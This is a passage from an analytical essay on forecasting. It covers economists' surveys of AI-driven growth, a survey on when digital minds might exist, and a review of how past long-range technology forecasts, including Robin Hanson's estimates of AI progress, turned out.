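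The dates also widen the gap between the two results. The three descriptions specify what AI can do at the end of 2030, but the first growth forecast covers 2025 to 2029, so even very capable AI that arrives in 2030 would hardly affect that average. The 2050 forecast has the opposite problem, because the descriptions leave out two decades of later progress. If two economists agreed about AI in 2030 but disagreed about AI in 2040, the calculation would treat them as disagreeing about economics. Karger and colleagues also capped growth at 10 percent in these calculations to stop a few extreme answers from dominating, which removes the part of the range where Korinek's and Epoch AI's figures fall.

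A better test is whether people who become more confident about AI also raise their growth forecasts. In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of experts and others who answer a monthly survey, some of the same questions. The median economist on the panel gave rapid AI progress a 20 percent chance, twice the figure in the main survey. Yet the median growth forecast to 2030 was still 2.5 percent, and the forecast for the rapid case was 3.0 percent, compared with 3.3 percent in the main survey. The two groups contain different economists, so the comparison isn't clean, but it supports Karger and colleagues. The panel's computer scientists expected 5 percent growth in the rapid case, and a quarter of them expected more than 9 percent.

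### Where AI stood in late 2026

The survey closed in February 2026, nearly five years before the date its three descriptions refer to. By the end of the year, AI had gone beyond some of the slow description. In October, Irwin and Brown (2026) wrote in *Robot economists' rise* that AI tools had become "shockingly good" at much of the economics profession's work, from academic research to newsroom analysis, which goes well beyond a literature review.

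The best evidence on software is indirect. The top score on the Remote Labor Index is 41 percent. Its projects typically take more than a working day, and many of them, such as animation, are probably harder for AI than code. AI has therefore very likely passed the slow mark of half of one-day software jobs, but the moderate mark of almost all five-day jobs is much further away. Filling an online grocery basket is much easier than meeting either mark.

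Physical abilities are behind. Humanoid robots are still rare, and the recent gains Anthropic reports came in simulations. Robotaxis serve only certain areas, which falls far short of the moderate description.

By late 2026, AI had passed the survey's description of slow progress for work done on a computer but probably fell short of it for work done by hand. The survey told respondents to choose the closest overall match, and someone applying that rule in 2030 may face the same mixture. Most respondents who departed from the descriptions expected faster progress in mental work than in robotics. The difference matters for growth because Korinek and colleagues' scenarios show how much wages and output can change when AI takes over office work but robotics does not advance.

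In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its own test, ForecastBench (de Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). A year earlier, de Neufville had thought AI couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. Researchers could now put Karger and colleagues' questions to an AI system every week at almost no cost.

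The answers would be hard to trust for the rapid case, though. When the institute tested AI systems about a year ago, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Specialists who spoke to Astral Codex Ten for its November article thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, and the institute is working on a better test. Success in a seasonal forecasting contest also doesn't show that people or AI systems can forecast 2050.

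### When computers might have experiences

The economists' forecasts concern what AI can do, whereas Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked when a computer might have subjective experiences. They use "digital mind" more narrowly than Hanson's readers would, to mean a computer system with the capacity for such experiences. An AI system that did all of an accountant's work but felt nothing wouldn't count. They also told respondents to ignore systems whose capacity for welfare (how well or badly their lives could go) was much lower than a typical human's.

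A survey in February and March 2025 covered 67 people recruited through digital-minds research groups, academic networks, AI organisations and professional contacts. The median estimates were a 90 percent chance that digital minds are possible in principle and a 73 percent chance that they will exist one day.

| By | Median chance that a digital mind exists |
| --- | --- |
| 2025 | 4.5% |
| 2030 | 20% |
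| 2040 | 40% |
| 2050 | 50% |
| 2100 | 65% |

The main argument that digital minds are possible was that experience depends on how a brain works rather than what it is made of. Sceptics answered that experience may need living tissue. Many respondents lowered their probability estimates, especially for later years, to allow for a catastrophe that would prevent anyone from building digital minds.

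Respondents thought brain simulations were the kind of computer system most likely to be capable of experience, but they expected machine-learning systems to come first. Most also expected general AI to arrive before any digital mind.

Forecasts differ greatly between groups. Caviola and Saad also asked people to guess their own group's median answer, and paid them partly for accuracy.

| Group | People | Median chance by 2040 | What members guessed, on average |
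| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digital-minds researchers | 18 | 50.5% | 42% |
| AI research and policy experts | 18 | 50% | 32% |
| Philosophers, scientists and other academics | 20 | 35% | 33% |
| Professional forecasters | 7 | 15% | 30% |
| No specific expertise | 4 | 31.5% | 32% |

Digital-minds researchers put the odds of digital minds more than three times as high as professional forecasters did. That could be because the researchers know more, or because people who think digital minds are unlikely rarely choose to study them. There were only seven forecasters, so their low figure might also be due to chance. The AI experts' guesses of other respondents' answers were 18 points too low. Many of them therefore either thought they knew something their colleagues didn't or underestimated how many people who expect digital minds had agreed to take part.

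Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who find digital minds plausible or important, and they recommend a larger survey by Caviola, Noemi Dreksler and others. In that survey, the median AI researcher and the median member of the American public both gave a 50 percent chance that AI with subjective experience will exist by 2050. The smaller survey's median matches this, which suggests that selection didn't distort it much. But the agreement between AI researchers and the public may mean that expertise in building AI doesn't help much with this forecast.

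### A billion minds in five years

For the growth forecast, respondents had to assume that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system created by 2040. The median answer was that within five years of its creation, digital minds together could have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans.

This is a forecast of total capacity, so a few systems with enormous capacity each could fulfil it. But most respondents doubted that systems with more than a thousand times a human's capacity would contribute much in the first ten years, so they seem to have had very large populations in mind. Going from one human equivalent to a billion in five years takes 30 doublings, or one every two months. But companies run many copies of a successful AI model from the moment they release it. If the first digital mind came as a million copies, ten doublings would be enough, or one every six months.

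That is plausible if chips are available, but the economy wouldn't necessarily grow as fast. If companies were already using the same systems before anyone decided that the systems had experiences, the number of digital minds would jump while output stayed the same.

### What a survey can add

The economists' forecasts for 2030 can be checked when the American government publishes the growth figures, which is an advantage over vaguer surveys. In August 2026 the World Economic Forum found that 69 percent of chief economists expected AI to help productivity over the next year, according to NDTV's *AI Growing Fast, But Most Economists Say It Won't Create Jobs*. Almost any outcome except a fall in productivity could fit most of those forecasts.

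The digital-minds forecasts can't be scored in the same way. The first one gave a 4.5 percent chance that digital minds would exist by a date that has now passed, but nobody can say whether they did, because there is no agreed way to test a computer for experience. Caviola and Saad could pay respondents for accurately predicting one another's answers, but not for accurate forecasts about digital minds.

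The most useful part of a survey about digital minds or transformative AI may be the reasons respondents give, because they show what a forecast depends on. Most economists expect growth below 4 percent even from AI that outperforms people at most tasks, which few readers of economists' models would have guessed.

The averages deserve less weight, because averaging only reduces mistakes that people make independently. If each of the 69 economists is typically wrong by 2 percentage points and their mistakes are unrelated, the average is typically wrong by about 0.24 points. But if half the variance of their mistakes comes from something they share, such as the belief that output needs workers, the average is typically wrong by about 1.4 points, and surveying another thousand economists would barely improve it.

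Forecasters draw on much of the same material. In Caviola and Saad's survey, one approach was to set the minimum chance of digital minds by 2030 at 0.1 percent, a figure from a philosophical paper. The paper used that figure only to be generous to sceptics and put the real chance much higher.

Cunningham's list has the same problem. An International Monetary Fund study of Europe reuses Acemoglu's 19.9, 23 and 27 percent, and the Penn Wharton Budget Model reuses the 23 percent. Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements based their assumption of 1.5 points of extra productivity growth on two earlier forecasts also on the list. Treating the modest forecasts as independent would count one study of computer vision several times.

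## How earlier long-range forecasts turned out

Forecasts for 2050 can't be scored yet, but many older ones can, and Hanson cites their record to defend his own. In a passage from *The Age of Em* that Alexander quotes on Slate Star Codex, Hanson says that the cost of batteries and solar cells falls predictably as factories make more of them. He also cites a research team that scored about a thousand technology forecasts and found them better than chance, even 10 to 25 years ahead. He adds that a 1967 book got most of its computer predictions right, and that in 1900 the engineer John Watkins foresaw many features of life a century later.

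Alexander thinks this overstates the case. He says that, apart from Watkins, these forecasters looked only 10 to 30 years ahead and mostly predicted simple numbers such as population size. Hanson describes a whole society that he expects in roughly a century.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked a panel to judge these forecasts, and Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, explains the scoring. Eight experts from industry and universities separately rated each forecast from 1 for a remarkable success to 5 for "What were they thinking?" A rating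 of 2 meant a good prediction that had come true, and 3 meant that it hadn't happened yet. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. That is fairly strict, since a forecast with six ratings of 2 and two of 3 would fail.

The panel passed about 45 percent of the forecasts. Among those it rated highest were cheap worldwide communication, possibly by satellite and "light pipes", and the widespread use of computers in business. Among those it rated lowest were human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for digging and mining.

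About 80 percent of the forecasts on computers and communication were right, and no other field did better than about 50 percent. The average for the other fields was lower than the 50 percent Hanson gives for other technology. If computing and communication made up 10 to 20 of the hundred forecasts, the rest were right 36 to 41 percent of the time.

Albright's explanation is that computing power was already growing steadily in 1967 and its cost was already falling, and both trends continued. He advises forecasters to look for trends like these, but it is hard to know which will last. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, points out that someone in 1966 who extrapolated the past pace of change in materials, transport and medicines would have expected far more than happened. They would have expected too little only in electronics. Kay also notes that automated grocery stores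 were technically feasible by the 1990s, but customers didn't want them. Much of Hanson's book depends on what ems would choose, which forecasters can't infer from a trend in computing costs.

Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on their list. Their odds for a separate list of "less likely" innovations work out to roughly 17 to 83 percent, so Muehlhauser infers that they gave each of the main hundred a probability above 83 percent, though he concedes that their wording is loose. He points out that nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same list, so it is hard to tell how impressive a 45 percent success rate is.

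### Scoring forecasts by the hundred

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, the team behind Hanson's thousand forecasts, published some of their results in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013). They found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, though they couldn't explain why, and that forecasters guessed too late about as often as too early. Hanson reports that milestones tended to arrive a few years ahead of their forecast dates, but the team's journal article gives no reason to expect AI milestones to come early.

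Muehlhauser, who studied forecasting for what is now Coefficient Giving, then commissioned a follow-up limited to forecasts of ten years or more. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, collected these forecasts from 16 documents, mostly by governments and international bodies. A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast period from the predicted date, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003. About 35 percent of the 435 forecasts Mullins could check succeeded. She estimated that random guesses would succeed 21 percent of the time.

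| Subject | Forecasts checked | Succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Population | 135 | 41% |
| Natural resources | 25 | 40% |
| Technology | 128 | 37% |
| Energy | 32 | 31% |
| Environment | 24 | 29% |
| The economy | 91 | 19% |

Economic forecasts came last, slightly below the random guesses. But the comparison is rough, because Mullins's random guesser picks a year for an event, which makes sense for a new vaccine but much less for a forecast that world output will grow 3.5 percent a year. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Muehlhauser says he doesn't find the benchmark convincing.

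Forecasts that extended a numerical trend had the highest success rate, at 48 percent, while those based on expert opinion had a rate of 16 percent. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 exercise at the research organisation RAND, so this is weak evidence against asking experts in general. RAND's forecasters also made vague predictions, such as "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and people still disagree about which machines would count.

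Mullins also found that forecasts of more than 20 years succeeded as often as ten-year forecasts, but the test for success allowed much larger errors at longer ranges. A ten-year forecast had to be within three years of the event, while a thirty-year forecast could be off by nine.

### Bombs and borders

Forecasts in politics have a better-designed test, though a small one. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) revisits forecasts that Tetlock collected from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. The forecasters estimated the chance that each country on a list would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged whether particular borders would change. The last deadlines passed in 2022.

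When specialists in nuclear proliferation gave an event a better than even chance, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for other forecasters. They also beat a formula that gave every country the true average rate of change, which nobody could have known in advance. Specialists in border disputes did no better than other forecasters, and errors on borders grew 2.5 times as fast as errors on proliferation as the forecasts looked further ahead.

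So expert knowledge can remain useful for 25 years, at least on some subjects. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and they attribute the forecasters' success to easy questions in a calm period of history. The start of an em economy or an AI takeoff would be fast and turbulent.

The 1997 group also estimated the chance of nuclear war within 25 years. The proliferation specialists averaged 11 percent and the others 18 percent. No war came, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse if war had broken out before 2007. Forecasts of explosive growth have the same problem. As long as it doesn't happen, someone who gives it a 2 percent chance will score better than someone who gives it 20 percent, but the better score is very weak evidence that 2 percent was the better estimate.

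### Economists' ten-year growth forecasts

The nearest thing to a test of economists' long-run forecasts comes from Japan. In *How often do economic forecasters get it right?*, Morikawa (2020) surveyed 608 people in 2006 and 2007, most of them academic economists, about Japan's growth over the next ten years. The survey told them to assume no major shocks, so he left the crisis years of 2008 and 2009 out of the comparison. Actual growth was 1.3 percent a year, and their forecasts were still too high by 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points. Over a decade, that is the difference between growing 14 percent and growing about 20 percent. The Japanese government's forecast was too high by 0.9 points. Specialists in macroeconomics and growth did slightly worse than other economists.

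Other forecasters have made the same kind of mistake. Researchers at the IMF (2015) found that ten-year growth forecasts by the IMF and the World Bank for 70 developing economies were too high on average. The forecasters hadn't allowed enough for the fact that countries growing unusually fast tend to slow down. According to Berkeley Lab's *What can history teach us about forecasts of energy use?* (2002), many major studies from the previous 50 years overestimated US energy use in 2000 because they made too little allowance for surprises.

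An error of half a point is small compared with the gap between forecasts of 2.5 and 15 percent growth. But none of these economies' growth rates changed several-fold during the forecast period, so we can't tell from this record whether economists would foresee such a change. Morikawa suggests that his respondents extrapolated past growth, which would explain why they were too optimistic when the economy slowed. If he is right, the same habit would lead them to underestimate growth if it accelerated.

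### Watkins and the year 2000

Watkins's 1900 article is the only example on Hanson's list that resembles *The Age of Em* in both its scope and the length of time it covers. Alexander judged only eight of its 28 predictions even somewhat correct. Watkins expected telephone calls to anywhere in the world and cameras that could send pictures across it. He also expected strawberries as large as apples, two-day trips to England on a cross between a submarine and a hovercraft, and pneumatic tubes delivering shopping to homes.

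A judge other than Alexander might give Watkins some credit for the tubes, since people now get their shopping delivered. Alexander notes that when Watkins was right, he had usually predicted that people would have a technology just beyond what existed in 1900.

Watkins wrongly predicted that English would drop the letters C, X and Q, which Alexander attributes to a belief that people get rid of whatever is inefficient. Hanson's reasoning is similar, since he often assumes that competition will push ems towards the most efficient institutions. This argument is stronger for firms, which can go bankrupt, than for alphabets, but people keep many inefficient habits that no competitor can profit from ending.

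Few people have tried to describe a society a century ahead, and few of their attempts have been scored, so a single article with a success rate of about 29 percent is too little evidence to tell whether anyone can do it.

### Five to ten percent in twenty years

One of Hanson's own forecasts has now largely been tested. In *AI Progress Estimate* (August 2012), Hanson guessed that AI had come 5 to 10 percent of the way to human abilities over the previous 20 years, at least in the areas he knew best, which dealt with probability. He saw no acceleration. He asked a few colleagues who had been in the field as long, and they roughly agreed. He later asked more researchers about their own subfields and used their answers in *The Age of Em*.

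An AI subfield that covers 5 to 10 percent of the distance to human-level ability in 20 years would need 200 to 400 years to cover all of it at the same pace. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson estimated that half of AI's subfields would reach human level in two to four centuries, and that an AI with broad abilities would take longer, so he expected ems (brain emulations) to come first.

Bayesian Investor defends Hanson's question as a way of getting experts to judge from the past record instead of guessing a date. That aim is reasonable, but nobody could measure the distance to human abilities, so the percentages were guesses too. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* compares Hanson's survey with a larger one from 2016 that asked a similar question. The same extrapolation gives 372 years using Hanson's answers and 36 years using the larger survey's. Grace (2015), in *Are AI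 surveys seeing the inside view?*, suggested that Hanson's small sample might have happened to include slow subfields or researchers who were hard to impress.

The method also requires progress to continue at the same speed. The table shows how long the remaining progress would take if the speed instead rose by a fixed percentage each year.

| Yearly rise in the speed of progress | Years left if 5% is done | Years left if 10% is done |
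| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 380 | 180 |
| 2% | 108 | 77 |
| 5% | 61 | 47 |
| 10% | 38 | 30 |
| 20% | 23 | 19 |

The difference between 5 and 10 percent changes the forecast by two centuries if progress doesn't accelerate, but by eight years if progress speeds up by 10 percent a year. Hanson's conclusion therefore depended mainly on his claim that progress wasn't accelerating. In the 2016 survey, 67 percent of respondents said it was, as did 44 percent of those who answered the question in Hanson's own survey.

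### The farm study

Alexander objected that progress should speed up anyway, because a richer world would spend more on AI research and have better tools for it. Hanson had already responded to this in the book, arguing that increasing research funding usually speeds up progress much less than proportionately. He cited a 2011 study by Julian Alston and colleagues. Alexander found that the study related crop yields to government spending on farm research. It didn't cover private spending, which he says usually has a much larger effect, or any field outside agriculture.

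He was right that a study of crops is weak evidence for a claim about AI. But the general point about funding was sound, as Bloom and colleagues' results for chips and crops show. Hanson's mistake was to treat weak returns to funding as if they ruled out acceleration, which also depends on how much the funding grows.

Investment by the five big technology companies that Wachter and Wachter studied rose almost fivefold between 2022 and 2026. Even if doubling the money raises the speed of progress by only 19 percent, that growth would raise the speed by about 10 percent a year. If that continued, it would shorten Hanson's 180 to 380 years to between 30 and 38. This is only an illustration, because much of the money went on computers that serve customers, and spending can't keep growing that fast for 30 years. But it shows that Hanson could have been right about farm research, and even about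 AI research, and still have been wrong by centuries.

### Fourteen years later

At Hanson's constant rate, AI in 2026 should be between 8.5 and 17 percent of the way from its 1992 abilities to human ones. Yet the best agent can do about 40 percent of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects as well as a professional. AI has also matched skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, and forecasting is close to the probability work Hanson knew best.

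On any ordinary reading, the estimate was badly wrong. AI hasn't reached human level in every field, least of all in physical work, and a determined defender could say that the remaining distance is enormous, but that defence would make the estimate impossible to test.

Part of the reason is that Hanson and his colleagues judged the field by the methods they knew. He thought progress might have slowed over 30 years, because a 1988 book by the computer scientist Judea Pearl had been such a big advance. Within a few months of his post, a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and most of the progress since has come from larger networks trained on more data.

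Alexander's 2016 review contains a better prediction. He expected AI to come before ems because engineers have usually built machines without copying biology. Cars don't have muscles, and the Wright brothers' aeroplane didn't flap its wings. He also complained that Hanson set aside large surveys of AI researchers but based his forecast for ems on the views of a few hopeful futurists, without asking any neuroscientists. That seems fair. Hanson had less evidence for his em date, roughly a century from 2016, than for his AI date.

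### Wrong dates and conditional forecasts

Armstrong and Sotala classify forecasts of when AI will arrive separately from conditional forecasts. Their example of a conditional forecast is Hanson's 1994 prediction that human-level AI would cause mass unemployment among ordinary people if it were cheap to run and easy to copy. His 2012 estimate has no bearing on whether that is true, because it concerned the speed of research, while the wage argument depends only on cheap copies and employers who prefer them.

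The failure counts against some of the book's other conditional claims, because Hanson supported them in the same way. He took a relation measured in one setting, such as farm research, and applied it to a very different one without working out what would change. His figures for tired ems and for the ages at which ems do their best work share this weakness, so readers have good reason to look up the studies behind them, as Alexander did with the farm study. One bad forecast can't show that these figures are wrong, and nobody can test them until an em exists.
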